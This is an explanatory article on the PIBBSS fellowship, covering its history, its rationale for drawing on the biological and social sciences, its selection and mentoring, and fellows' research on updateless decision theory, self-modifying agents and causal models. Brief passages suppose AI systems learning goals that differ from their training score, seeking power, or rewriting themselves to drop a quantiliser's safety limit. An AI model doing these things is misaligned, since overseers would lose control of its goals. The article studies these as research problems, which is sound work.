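# The PIBBSS Fellowship: Recruiting Natural and Complex-Systems Scientists into Research on AI Agency and Alignment

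## What is PIBBSS, and why did it look outside computer science?

PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) is a nonprofit organisation that brings researchers from other sciences and from philosophy into work on AI safety. Its main programme is a three-month summer fellowship in which a neuroscientist, an ecologist or a legal theorist, for example, works on one problem in AI safety, usually with a mentor already in the field. Nora Ammann and a colleague known as TJ founded the organisation in 2021. It has been called Principles of Intelligence since 2025, although the fellowship keeps the old acronym. When PIBBSS announced the first fellowship, for the summer of 2022, the founders asked what biological and social systems can teach the people who design AI.

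### Alignment and its branches

Most current AI systems are neural networks, long chains of simple arithmetic whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. A training procedure sets these values automatically. It runs the network on examples, measures the error in its output, and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, repeating this until the network performs well. Developers choose how to measure the error, but they do not directly choose what the network learns to do to reduce it.

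Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes the field's aim more broadly, as techniques that ensure AI systems do no harm. That would also cover damage that arises between several systems that each do as their owners ask. In *What Biological & Social Systems Can Teach us About AI*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution podcast from around the end of 2023, Ammann said the worry is that AI systems are becoming more capable, people are handing them more consequential decisions, and nobody knows how to make them reliably do what we want.

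Agency is the capacity to pursue goals by choosing actions. What counts as agency is a research question, because some cases, such as a company or a bacterium swimming towards sugar, are harder to classify than a person, who has agency, or a stone, which does not.

Agent foundations is the branch of alignment that studies that question and related ones about what goals, beliefs and decisions are, mostly without reference to any particular AI system. In a review of the first fellowship, PIBBSS described the practical hope as characterising the kinds of agency that developers should steer towards, such as corrigibility (a willingness to accept correction), and the kinds they should avoid, such as power-seeking.

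Researchers in prosaic alignment start with current machine-learning methods, or extensions of them, and try to make the resulting systems safe. Much of this work relies on interpretability, the study of what a neural network computes internally. Developers can read every parameter of their own network, but they can learn very little from billions of numbers alone. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes the goal more loosely, as systems that human operators can easily analyse and understand.

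### A short chronology

- 2021: Ammann and TJ start PIBBSS. Ammann's background, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nora Ammann* profile, is in philosophy of science, political philosophy and complex systems, meaning systems of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour is hard to predict from the parts. (In a later call for applicants, PIBBSS dated its own inception to 2022, the year of the first fellowship.)
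- 2022: Twenty fellows and fourteen mentors take part in the first summer. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker, supports it, and Charles University's Center for Theoretical Study in Prague is among the partners.
- 2023: A second fellowship follows. In the autumn PIBBSS opens an affiliate programme, which pays researchers for six months or longer to pursue an agenda of their own.
- 2024: Ammann leaves to join the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British state research funder. As Nora Ammann, in *New Executive Team & Board*, explained, Lucas Teixeira took over the research side and Dušan Nešić kept charge of operations, while Ammann moved to the board.
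- 2025: The organisation becomes Principles of Intelligence, in the course of a turn towards research of its own.
- 2026: The summer cohort meets in London. PIBBSS also announces a first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027, and counts more than 73 alumni.

### The epistemic bet

Ammann calls the reasoning behind this an "epistemic bet" about where useful knowledge will come from. The steps in that reasoning are as follows.

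1. The AI systems that worry people most do not exist yet, so nobody can observe them or experiment on them.
2. Brains, organisms, insect colonies, markets and institutions already behave intelligently, and scientists can study them now.
3. Some principles of intelligent behaviour hold whatever a system is made of and whatever its size.
4. Specialists in those natural and social systems know things about such principles, and about how to find them, that AI researchers do not.

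If all four hold, then pairing the specialists with alignment researchers should produce knowledge about advanced AI that neither group would reach alone.

The argument for PIBBSS begins with what Ammann calls epistemic access. Scientists normally test a hypothesis against the thing it describes, which is impossible with AI that doesn't exist yet. Engineers build something, watch it fail and try again, but this may be unwise with future AI, since one failure of a very powerful system could do serious harm. Research on future AI therefore needs a stand-in, and Ammann told The Cognitive Revolution that she sorts alignment research by the stand-in it uses. People doing prosaic work study today's systems and assume that future ones will resemble them in the ways that matter. People who reason from decision theory study an ideally rational agent and assume that very capable systems will come close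 to it. PIBBSS would study intelligence where it already occurs and use that as its stand-in.

Each of these options rests on an assumption that nobody can yet check, so Ammann argues for pursuing several and does not claim that hers should replace the others. She also thinks the approach is useful for current AI. Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to understand densely connected networks of cells, and interpretability researchers face a similar problem with artificial neural networks.

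Ammann uses a deliberately broad notion of intelligent behavior that covers not only brains but also markets and embryos, which most people would consider a stretch. An economy allocates resources in a way no single planner could, and an embryo grows from one cell into a body with its parts in the right places. She wants to know how these systems work so systematically, without first settling on a definition of intelligence. She holds off for a good reason. Human minds evolved to notice events at certain speeds and sizes, and an AI system might act at others, so concepts modelled on people could miss it. The biologist Michael Levin, whom PIBBSS invited to its speaker series, works with a similarly broad idea. Levin considers a system intelligent to the degree that it can reach a goal despite changed circumstances and new disturbances, and groups of cells building a body can do this without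 a brain.

Ammann's argument depends mainly on the claim that different systems share some principles, and that these are mostly independent of what the systems are made of. The parallels don't have to be perfect. She takes her test for when a comparison is usable from *The Sciences of the Artificial*, by the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon. On this view, two systems can stand in for each other if they do the same job in relation to their surroundings, and if one can predict the behaviour of interest while ignoring most of their inner detail. Simon gave the example of electricity. Current from a nuclear plant and current from a windmill obey the same equations, so a household doesn't need to know which it is getting. Ammann proposes that intelligent behaviour is a similarly robust abstraction.

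One way to describe the difficulty is by comparison with electricity, where physicists had Maxwell's equations before anyone relied on power stations being interchangeable.

 For intelligence nobody has the equivalent equations, and whether any exist is the very thing the bet is about.

The last step, about specialists, is a claim about the division of labour. To carry an idea from one field into another, a person has to know both fields in detail, find concepts that might carry over, check that the comparison is close enough to be useful, and work out where it fails. Few alignment researchers have time for that. Steve Byrnes, who learned neuroscience for his alignment research, was the exception the organisers could name in 2022. Most scientists in the other fields had not heard of alignment, and they had no career incentive to work on it.

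Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher who helped the founders present their case, compared their position with that of the zoologist Arik Kershenbaum. In *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy*, Kershenbaum asks what we can know about alien life without a single specimen. He reasons from natural selection, which constrains what organisms do much more tightly than what they look like, since function depends less on the details of a particular planet. He can therefore describe how aliens would behave more precisely than how they would look. Shimi's point was that we can make disciplined inferences about something unseen if we understand the constraints on it.

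But Kershenbaum can assume that aliens evolved, while AI systems did not, or at least not in the same sense. The founders therefore need either a constraint more general than natural selection or some reason to think that training resembles it.

### Natural selection and the training of a network

On paper the resemblance is close. For a population whose traits vary in a simple, bell-shaped way, geneticists describe one generation of selection with the equation

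Δz = G ∇ ln W

Here z stands for the population's average traits and W for its average fitness. The term ∇ ln W is the direction in which a shift in the traits would raise fitness fastest, and G records how much heritable variation the population has in each trait, and how the traits vary together. The basic rule for training a neural network is

Δθ = −η ∇L

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error and η for the size of the step. In both cases a slope drives the change, and in both cases a complicated thing emerges that nobody designed part by part.

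Alignment researchers see a warning in human evolution. Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet people generally pursue food, sex, status and friendship, which used to go along with having descendants, rather than descendants themselves, and many use contraception. Evan Hubinger and colleagues made the comparison well known in *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019). They argued that a network trained on one score might itself come to search for ways of achieving a goal, and that this goal might differ from the score. Ammann used the same example on The Cognitive Revolution, adding that it neglects some nuance.

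Evolution and training differ first in G. Without heritable variation, G is zero and selection stops, however steep the slope. The philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith accordingly defines what evolution acts on as a "Darwinian population", a collection that can change by natural selection. A training run normally has no population. It changes a single network and calculates the slope directly, whereas evolution follows it through births and deaths. Mutation, recombination and the effects of small populations have no obvious counterparts in training.

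A second break bears more directly on the warning. Selection acts on genomes, but people acquire most of their particular wants during their lives, in brains that the genome only partly specifies. Training adjusts the parameters that produce the behaviour. Perhaps, then, contraception shows what happens when a crude outer process builds a learner and leaves it to learn alone, and an ordinary training run leaves less room for that. Developers can also inspect a network halfway through and change the score, which nobody did for early humans. (They may of course remove only the symptoms they can see.)

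Human evolution is one case in which optimising hard for a score produced something that pursues other ends, so we know this is possible. We can't infer from that case how likely it is for a given network, which is why someone has to study networks. The organisers ran into the same limit. After the first summer, PIBBSS reported that anyone applying evolutionary theory to a particular phenomenon in deep learning lacked a rich enough account of how the two correspond.

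### What if the differences are the ones that matter?

The evolution case is an instance of a more general objection, that natural and artificial systems may differ in the respects that matter for safety. An organism has to keep itself alive in an open-ended world and work out for itself which features of that world are relevant. Some philosophers of biology hold that an algorithm never faces this task, because it works inside a small world whose rules somebody has already fixed. If goals and agency arise from the need to stay alive, what biologists know about them may be of little help in understanding software.

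Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, raised a more practical version of this concern. He tries to avoid analogies when he studies current AI because he finds they confuse more often than they help. A body has cells, tissues and a whole organism, with control and feedback passing between these levels. Labenz saw little like this in a transformer, the network design behind most language models, and asked how anyone is supposed to know which comparisons to believe.

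Ammann answered that no single comparison is true and that one should always be suspicious of comparisons, so she recommends using several. If independent perspectives on a poorly understood thing agree about a feature, that feature deserves more confidence than one that only a single perspective suggests. She also distinguishes loose comparisons, which can only suggest hypotheses, from mathematical models, which can help test them. The founders treat the differences between natural and artificial systems as findings. They set out to learn, among other things, how far the same principles govern both, and a comparison that fails in a specific place shows where it matters what a system is made of.

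This is a reasonable reply, but it has two weak points. First, agreement between perspectives is strong evidence only if they are independent, and brains, ant colonies and markets are all made by, or out of, evolved creatures. A feature the three share could be a result of evolution and absent from trained systems. Second, finding where a comparison fails requires examining both systems, which is possible with present-day networks but not with the future systems that motivated the bet. The founders therefore have to test their comparisons on current AI and hope the results apply to later systems, as prosaic researchers also assume.

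The organisers saw the danger of shallow analogies from the start, citing for example the attempts to forecast AI from facts about biology that Eliezer Yudkowsky had criticised. Their first safeguard was to pair each fellow with a mentor. The fellow should know where the original theory stops applying, and the mentor should notice when it does not fit AI.

### The research map

Ammann and TJ mapped the research the bet covers into six clusters. PIBBSS lists the clusters' names, and the interview and the first cohort's work suggest the kinds of questions that fit under each.

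- Understanding and Interpreting Minds and Cognition takes in neuroscience, cognitive science and philosophy of mind, with questions such as how brains come to reason or to model other minds, and what that implies for reading a neural network.
- Safe Interfaces to Human Preferences concerns how an AI system can learn and serve what people want without manipulating them.
- Processes of Knowledge Production and Reflection concerns how people and machines arrive at knowledge and revise it, including how a scientific discovery relates to what a trained model contains.
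- Social and Economic Coordination asks what happens when many AI systems and people interact, and draws on game theory, economics and ecology.
- Evolutionary Selection for X asks which properties selection tends to produce, the "X" being a blank for traits such as modularity, the division of a system into semi-separate parts.
- Information and Goals in Autonomous Behavior asks how goal-directed behaviour arises from simple components, and whether anyone could measure agency across different systems as physicists learned to measure temperature.

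Ammann and TJ distilled these headings from conversations with the mentors about their interdisciplinary interests. The map therefore records what alignment researchers hoped to get from other sciences, and a biologist or an economist might have chosen different headings.

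## How does the fellowship choose, pair and support its fellows?

PIBBSS aims the fellowship at people who have a doctorate or are working on one, often in a field that has little to do with computers. Since 2024 its calls have also encouraged people without those credentials to apply if they have comparable research experience. Many fellows had never worked on AI safety before joining, so the organisers must guess how well applicants will do in a field that is new to them.

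### From application to offer

Applicants first send a CV and a statement of motivation. For the winter 2026 cohort, PIBBSS asked for a statement of 600 to 800 words and optional samples of earlier work. Applicants don't need to have a project already. Board members, alumni, mentors and other people who have worked extensively with PIBBSS read the applications, according to a forum reply from the organisation. Applicants who pass this stage do a work trial, such as writing a research proposal, and then have interviews. PIBBSS looks for a suitable mentor before making a final decision.

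The readers probably learn more from the work trial than from the CV, because a proposal shows whether an ecologist with a strong publication record can also connect ecology to a problem in AI.

PIBBSS reported that 121 people applied for the 2022 cohort. The organisers invited about 60 of them to do a work task and about 40 to an interview. Twenty people, roughly one applicant in six, accepted offers, though PIBBSS may have made more offers than that. Applications grew after 2022, and PIBBSS made the first stage more selective so that about the same number of people passed it each year.

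This system relies on readers who know the organisation well, and PIBBSS has said that it would need a more robust one for a larger fellowship. It also lets people who already share the organisers' taste in research choose the next cohort. For winter 2026, PIBBSS relied more on interviews. After submitting a written application, applicants went through several rounds in which they discussed their interests, developed a proposal and found a mentor.

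### Which disciplines the fellows come from

The 2022 cohort had about five philosophers, four people from physics and complex systems, four from neuroscience and cognitive science, three biologists, two economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six of the twenty fellows had almost no previous exposure to AI risk. Ten knew about it but not about the technical discussion, and four had technical exposure.

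PIBBSS listed sociology, political economy and legal theory among the fields it sought in its first call for applicants, but it attracted fewer good candidates from law, political theory and institutional economics than the organisers had hoped. The 2023 cohort leaned towards the natural sciences again. Ammann and Nešić (Nora and Dusan, 2024) attribute this to having gained traction mainly in neuroscience, evolutionary theory, natural philosophy and dynamical systems (the mathematics of how things change over time).

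PIBBSS has since widened its search. In its call for summer 2025, it also invited people who study mathematics, philosophy or engineering, and it listed mathematics first among the relevant fields for winter 2026. Mathematicians fit the founders' original reasoning a little less well, because they bring methods but not necessarily knowledge of any naturally intelligent system.

In 2025, a special track on cooperation among AI systems, supported by the Cooperative AI Foundation, gave social scientists another route into the fellowship. PIBBSS reserved up to six places for the track and suggested that it might suit behavioural economists, political scientists and anthropologists, among others. It also offered $300 to anyone who referred a successful applicant to the fellowship.

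### Finding a mentor

For the first summer, alignment researchers proposed projects and PIBBSS looked for fellows with the right expertise. In one sample proposal, a researcher wondered whether models from ecology could help predict whether AI will take the form of general agents or of many specialised services. These models describe how energy-rich habitats such as rainforests contain many species with specialised ways of getting food, while poorer habitats contain fewer species, several of which are more versatile.

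The founders started with the mentors because it may take months to find out whether a comparison between two fields is deep or shallow. They treated a mentor's willingness to spend a summer on an idea as the best available sign of its value. This is sensible, but it favours ideas that alignment researchers already find exciting. A biologist who sees something they have all missed would first need to persuade one of them.

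Fellows now have more say because they can develop a proposal during the interviews, but some mentors still set narrow terms. One mentor who offered to take fellows in summer 2026 wanted mathematicians who had proved original theorems, and planned to have them choose from a prepared list of projects.

### Working without a mentor

Experienced alignment researchers are scarce, so the number of willing mentors limits how many fellows PIBBSS can take. After the first summer, the organisers considered using less of each mentor's time. They thought staff, other fellows and junior AI researchers could give some of the feedback instead.

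In 2023, the fellowship had 11 mentors for 18 fellows. Most mentors took one fellow, some took two, and a handful of fellows had no mentor. According to Nora and Dusan, the organisers let a fellow work without a mentor only if they were excited about the proposed research and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. Looking back, they judged that the arrangement had "essentially worked well" and could ease the shortage of mentors.

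We should be careful about how much we conclude from this, because the organisers picked the fellows they thought least likely to need help and then assessed the result themselves. Even if independent people do well without a mentor, a typical biologist new to AI might not. Without a mentor, somebody else also has to notice when a theory doesn't fit AI. In 2023 the fellows could turn to the organisers, each other and the researchers they met at retreats.

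### Learning the field

Teaching begins before the summer. The 2022 fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk, then met outside Oxford for the first of two retreats. Some sessions covered the standard arguments for worrying about AI, including instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources. Others introduced information theory and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. The organisers also taught fellows to look for where comparisons between natural and artificial systems fail.

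The second retreat took place near Prague a few weeks before the fellowship ended. Fellows presented their work for criticism and practised "double crux", a technique in which two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. One disagreement was about whether representations play a different role in human cognition than in that of cells.

Between retreats, the organisers held weekly check-ins and invited a speaker about every two weeks. They also gave individual research advice, though some fellows got more than others.

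The curriculum was weakest on machine learning. PIBBSS concluded that fellows who wanted to work on current AI needed more technical grounding than it had given them. It planned to add teaching on learning algorithms and interpretability, and to give more weight to previous experience when choosing people for such projects. Feedback from the 2024 summer still included a request for more technical support with experiments. PrincInt's *Principles of Intelligence is hiring* (2026) advertised for a research manager in London who knew enough mathematics and machine learning to supervise fellows.

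### Getting the work out

The organisers' main disappointment in 2022 was how little of their progress fellows published during the summer. When a forum reader asked why the organisers' review had no links to the projects it praised, the organisers replied that much of the work was unpublished. Some fellows had submitted manuscripts to academic venues, some were still working on their projects, and some had mainly been trying to inform their mentors' research.

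Part of the problem was that academic hiring rewards papers more than forum posts. Papers take much longer to appear, and until they do, nobody outside the project can criticise or build on the work. PIBBSS decided to look more carefully at applicants with competing commitments and to push everyone to release intermediate results.

In 2023 each fellow therefore had to write three project reports, at the start, middle and end of the summer. A report set out:

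- the goal of the research and the plan for reaching it
- a theory of change, meaning an account of how the results would help make AI safer
- a pre-mortem, in which the fellow imagines that the project has failed and explains why
- progress so far

The summer ended with a public symposium, where fellows presented their projects to about 170 visitors. The deadline gave them a reason to finish something, and many of the talks stayed available afterwards.

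Nora and Dusan believe the reports increased the amount and quality of written work. They may be right, although one of the 18 fellows submitted none. The organisers also changed several other things that year. The average fellow had about three more years of research experience than in 2022, and the whole cohort spent six weeks together in Prague. Any of these changes could have led to more and better writing, and nobody ran a comparison to separate their effects.

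### How the programme changed from year to year

The table sets the cohorts side by side, with a dash for each missing figure.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Place | Time together | Monthly stipend | Typical seniority | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 20 | 14 | Remote, with an optional office in Prague | Two retreats | $3,000 | Graduate-level experience, some more junior | First cohort |
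| 2023 | 18 | 11 | Remote, then Prague | Six weeks, plus retreats | – | Late-stage PhD or postdoc | Reports, symposium, shared residence |
| 2024 | 12 | At least 9 | London | Three months | – | Higher than in 2023 | Dedicated director, no closing retreat |
| 2025 | 17 | – | San Francisco | Summer residence | $3,000, plus $1,000 for housing if relocating | PhD or postdoc | Cooperative AI track |
| Summer 2026 | – | – | London | Three months | $4,000, plus housing support | – | Higher stipend |
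| Winter 2026–27 | About 20 planned | – | Cape Town | About three months | $3,000, plus housing, workday meals and a return flight | PhD or postdoc | First winter cohort |

PIBBSS began choosing more senior fellows in response to the first summer, when those with little research experience struggled and would have benefited from more structure. It became less willing to take people below graduate level, and by 2024 the cohort included an assistant professor of mathematics from Toronto. It still made exceptions, such as a journalist who used the summer to prepare for writing about AI safety. PIBBSS credited the greater seniority with more sophisticated and complete results. But as the organisers had already recognised, late-stage doctoral students and postdocs are under the most pressure to produce academic papers, so choosing them makes the conflict over what to publish, and when, more likely.

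In 2024 PIBBSS moved the programme to LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London, and hosted the fellows there for all three months. Fellows liked the free meals and being around so many people working on similar problems. PIBBSS also hired Clem von Stengel as a dedicated programme director. The year before, two people had shared the organising, which amounted to about one and a half full-time jobs, and Ammann had since left. Von Stengel arranged extra events with researchers in London, which some fellows valued highly.

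Money was short that year, so PIBBSS cut the retreat that normally came just before the symposium. It later regretted this because it had underestimated how much a clear ending mattered to the group. Feedback from the summer also included a wish for better cohesion, even though this cohort had lived and worked in one city for longer than any before it. PIBBSS said it would bring the closing retreat back when it could afford to, and included one in the plan for winter 2026.

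PIBBSS held its 2025 programme in San Francisco, though it was still deciding between Berkeley and London when it opened applications. Manifund's *The Fox Says* records 17 fellows in residence at Mox, a workspace that opened in February 2025 for AI safety and effective altruism groups.

For summer 2026, PrincInt returned to London and raised the stipend to $4,000 a month. The Cape Town cohort followed in November. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* describes an earlier South African fellowship, which AI Safety South Africa based on PIBBSS's methods and ran with PrincInt as a collaborator. Two cohorts a year require two rounds of selection, and in 2026 PrincInt advertised for a programme director to run both.

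### What one more fellow costs

In late 2024 PIBBSS estimated, based on the previous year's spending, that adding one fellow for three months cost about $20,000. The stipend, at $3,000 a month, accounts for $9,000 of that, leaving about $11,000 for everything else. The rise to $4,000 a month in 2026 would add $3,000 per fellow if nothing else changed.

The $20,000 per fellow is a marginal cost, calculated on the assumption that other money already covers fixed costs, so a whole cohort costs more than $20,000 times the number of fellows. For the 17 fellows of 2025, that multiplication would give $340,000. According to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* (2025), the grant-maker Open Philanthropy recommended $1,686,290 for the summer fellowship in April 2025, about five times as much, although the money may have been meant for more than one summer.

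## What did fellows add to the theory of agency and decision?

About five of the twenty fellows in the first summer worked on agent foundations. In 2023 and 2024, most fellows in this area used tools from mathematics, economics or philosophy to study what an agent is and how it should make decisions. Only a few used biology, although the founders had bet that alignment research lacked knowledge of natural systems.

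### Choosing before the facts are in

Martín Soto, who came from mathematical logic, worked in the summer of 2023 with Abram Demski of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for theoretical alignment research. They studied updatelessness, an idea about the standpoint from which an agent should choose.

The usual example is a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. Someone who predicts people's choices very reliably tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, being a person who pays is worth

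½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950

and being a person who refuses is worth nothing. But once you have seen heads, the $10,000 is out of reach and paying just loses you $100. An agent that updates on the toss therefore refuses, even though a minute earlier it would gladly have bound itself to pay. An updateless agent picks the policy that looked best before the toss and carries it out, so it pays without having to bind itself.

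Now suppose the predictor uses a distant digit of pi instead of a coin. An agent with enough computing time can calculate the digit. To be updateless about it, the agent must choose based on what it believed before calculating it. Ordinary probability theory can't represent that earlier uncertainty, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start.

An algorithm called a logical inductor fills part of this gap. It puts prices between 0 and 1 on mathematical statements and lets imaginary traders bet at those prices. It then adjusts the prices so that no trader with limited computing power can make unlimited profits at limited risk. The prices serve as probabilities, which improve the longer the algorithm runs.

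*Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* describes a case in which an agent built on this algorithm still fails. The agent knows the value of a bit, b, but a predictor that is otherwise far more powerful does not. The agent can take $5 or $10. When b is 1, it also gets a large reward if the predictor expects it to take the $5 when b is 0. But once the agent learns that b is 0, it has no reason to take the $5. The predictor foresees this, so the agent misses the large reward whenever b is 1.

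Demski had proposed a partial repair in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*. The agent runs a logical inductor briefly and uses its rough estimates to choose a policy for using the better estimates of an inductor that runs longer. Demski didn't expect this to yield the insight that a real solution would. One difficulty is choosing when to end the short run. If it ends too early, the agent doesn't understand its problem, and if it ends too late, the agent already knows the digit. In *Two Types of Updatelessness*, Demski saw no neat dividing line between too early and too late.

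The size of a policy is also a problem, because a policy has to cover every sequence of observations that the agent might receive. Thirty yes-or-no observations already make more than a billion sequences, and a logical inductor can't answer questions about them one at a time. As *UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* explains, the inductor's traders may look at any price before they bet, so the algorithm has to work out all its beliefs together, which it can do only for a comparatively small number of statements.

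### Soto's algorithm and the properties that conflict

Soto listed the properties that a good decision procedure should have and looked for an algorithm with all of them. One was that the agent should act just as it would if it had been able to commit in advance, so that it never needs to. He formalizes this in his report as a "tiling" result. An agent's properties tile if the agent preserves them over time, even when it could change how it makes decisions.

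In the resulting algorithm, a population of participants jointly improves a data structure that the agent uses to make decisions. Nora and Dusan report that the algorithm had many of the desired properties but lacked some important ones, without listing which. They also say the properties were loosely defined, so part of the work was finding out which ones were compatible.

Soto explained the main conflict in a later post, *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*. An agent that lets its actions depend on what it learns can respond well to its situation, but other agents can exploit that dependence.

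Suppose two agents are dividing ten coins. If neither demands more than five, they get five each. If only one demands seven, it gets seven and the other gets three. If both demand seven, neither gets anything. An agent that responds sensibly to its partner's demand will accept three when the partner firmly demands seven, so a partner who knows this will demand seven. The agent could protect itself by deciding in advance to ignore its partner's demand. But if both agents do this and commit to seven, they both get nothing. Alignment researchers call the rush to commit first a commitment race.

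The agent can't avoid this problem by looking at all the information first and then deciding what to disregard, because that decision would depend on what it saw, and a rival could exploit that dependence. It has to decide beforehand, using its initial beliefs. Soto concludes that no single rule can determine how much an agent's actions should depend on information for all agents, regardless of their initial beliefs. Two updateless agents with different initial beliefs may therefore choose policies that conflict.

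The alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information, since it can learn anything as long as it reacts as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, and said that his argument concerned how the agent uses information, not whether it acquires it. He also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem. As a system improves at Go, it becomes better able to beat a human but not a copy of itself, and bargaining with an equally capable rival may be more like playing the copy.

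Another reader suggested as a compromise that agents be updateless about observations but update on the results of their own calculations. They would lose some money if a predictor used a digit of pi, but would never have a motive to avoid thinking clearly. Soto replied that the line between calculation and observation may not be sharp, and that some agents might refuse the compromise if they saw an advantage in exploiting what others calculate.

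A third exchange was about whether an agent that wants to bind itself is flawed. A commenter named Sylvester pointed to sophisticated choice, a standard philosophical theory in which an agent foresees its later decisions and plans around them. Such an agent would refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging, yet it never abandons a plan. Soto answered that he was asking for more than this, because he wanted a theory and its self-binding version to always lead to the same actions. Sylvester thought this requirement began to assume what it was meant to show. I think this is the most basic of the disagreements, because someone who sees nothing wrong with wanting to bind oneself has much less reason to look for an updateless algorithm.

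A LessWrong moderator promoted the post to the forum's selected articles, but thought that Soto had described updatelessness slightly inaccurately in places. Soto wrote the underlying report with Demski and Alex Appel for the fellowship's 2023 symposium, and lists it as a working paper.

Demski has continued working on tiling. Earlier researchers studied agents that must prove their actions meet some standard, and ran into Löb's theorem, which limits how far a logical system can trust its own proofs. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility instead, covering several versions of updateless decision theory. Updateless decision theory is still disputed, and in *Coherent Care* Demski interrupts plans for the next theorem to address friends who remain unconvinced by it.

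### Agents that can rewrite themselves

Cecilia Wood, another 2023 fellow, studied agents that can change their own goals or how they make decisions. Economists usually describe a rational agent with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's framework, in which anyone whose preferences satisfy a few axioms acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. Wood found that a formalism for self-modifying agents covers more cases than this framework.

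Wood then applied it to agents that optimise less aggressively. One example is a quantiliser, which picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of its options instead of always taking the top one. If a safe but unimaginative planner would choose a certain disastrous plan once in a thousand times, a quantiliser that picks from the best tenth of that planner's choices would choose it at most once in a hundred. If the plan had the highest score, a maximiser would choose it every time.

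This protection does little if the agent removes it. Turning into a maximiser looks like an improvement when judged by the score alone, so it may well rank in the best tenth of options for a quantiliser that can rewrite itself. Wood asked whether milder forms of optimisation would survive in an agent with that ability.

Nora and Dusan quote an unnamed mentor from that summer who credited a fellow with proving that a weak form of reflective stability is equivalent to dynamic consistency. Roughly, an agent is reflectively stable if it would not choose to replace its way of deciding, and dynamically consistent if it sticks to its plans. The same fellow found necessary and sufficient conditions for a stronger form of stability. The fellow may have been Wood, whose subject closely matches these results, but they would also fit Soto's subject.

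### Causes at several levels of description

An agent can be described as a person with intentions or as a very large number of cells, and the second description determines the first. The usual mathematics of causation handles this kind of dependence badly. Magdalena Wache spent the 2024 fellowship working on an alternative. The preprint *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, 2024) presented it that December.

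Researchers normally represent causes with a graph, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A rule called d-separation lets them read from the arrows which variables carry no information about each other. The rule breaks down when one variable is an exact function of others. The temperature of a gas, for instance, is a function of the energies of its particles. Imagine a thermometer that shows the temperature plus some random error. Three facts hold:

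- If you know the temperature, the particle energies tell you nothing more about the reading.
- If you know the particle energies, the temperature tells you nothing more about the reading, because you could have calculated it.
- The energies and the temperature together do tell you something about the reading.

In any graph that matches the first two facts, d-separation also makes the reading independent of the energies and the temperature together, which contradicts the third fact. So no graph represents this simple case correctly.

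Garrabrant and colleagues start from independent sources of randomness, which they call factors. If the factors are the sets Ω₁, Ω₂, …, Ωₙ, then a possible outcome of the whole system consists of one element from each, and the set of all outcomes is the product

Ω = Ω₁ × Ω₂ × … × Ωₙ

A probability distribution "factorises" over Ω if the probability of every outcome is the product of the probabilities of its parts. Any variable, such as a particle's energy or the temperature, is a function of the outcome. The history of a variable X, written H(X), is the smallest set of factors that determines X. Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factors.

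The main theorem connects this definition with ordinary statistics:

H(X) ∩ H(Y) = ∅ if and only if X and Y are independent in every distribution that factorises over Ω.

For example, let A and B be independent coin flips, recorded as 0 or 1, each with its own factor. Let C = A XOR B, which is 0 when the flips match and 1 when they differ. The histories are then H(A) = {1}, H(B) = {2} and H(C) = {1, 2}. A and B have disjoint histories, so they are independent however biased the coins are. A and C share factor 1, so the theorem implies that they are dependent for some bias of the coins.

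With fair coins, A and C nevertheless look independent, since knowing A leaves C at fifty-fifty. To see what is going on, let p be the probability that A is 0 and q the probability that B is 0. The gap between the joint probability and the product of the separate ones is

P(A=0, C=0) − P(A=0) P(C=0) = p(1 − p)(2q − 1)

If A is genuinely random, this is zero only when q is exactly one half. With q at 0.51, C is 0 with probability 0.51 when A is 0 and with probability 0.49 when A is 1. (Garrabrant and colleagues put the 51% bias in A itself. That is a slip, since a bias in A leaves A and C independent and makes B and C dependent.)

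| Pair | Histories | Structurally independent? | Independent with fair coins? | Independent if only B is biased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | {1} and {2} | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A and C | {1} and {1, 2} | No | Yes | No |
| B and C | {2} and {1, 2} | No | Yes | Yes |
| A and B, once C is known | {1, 2} and {1, 2} | No | No | No |

The last row needs a more careful definition of history. If we learn that C is 0, only the outcomes 00 and 11 remain, and the two factors can no longer vary separately. A history that takes C into account must therefore include every factor that this information ties together. A and B then have the same history, and anyone who knows A and C can work out B.

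The coins also suggest why the full theorem is true. Any claim of independence amounts to a polynomial equation in the probabilities of the factors, like the one above, and a polynomial that is zero throughout a small region is zero everywhere. So if an independence still holds after every sufficiently small change to the probabilities, it holds for all probabilities and reflects the structure of the process, while an accidental one fails after some small change to a coin's probabilities.

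Histories also give variables an order in time. A counts as earlier than C because its history is a proper part of C's, and A can't become known after C in any process that reveals the factors one by one. This order agrees with the arrows for variables in an ordinary causal graph. The new models can represent everything such graphs can, plus cases like the gas.

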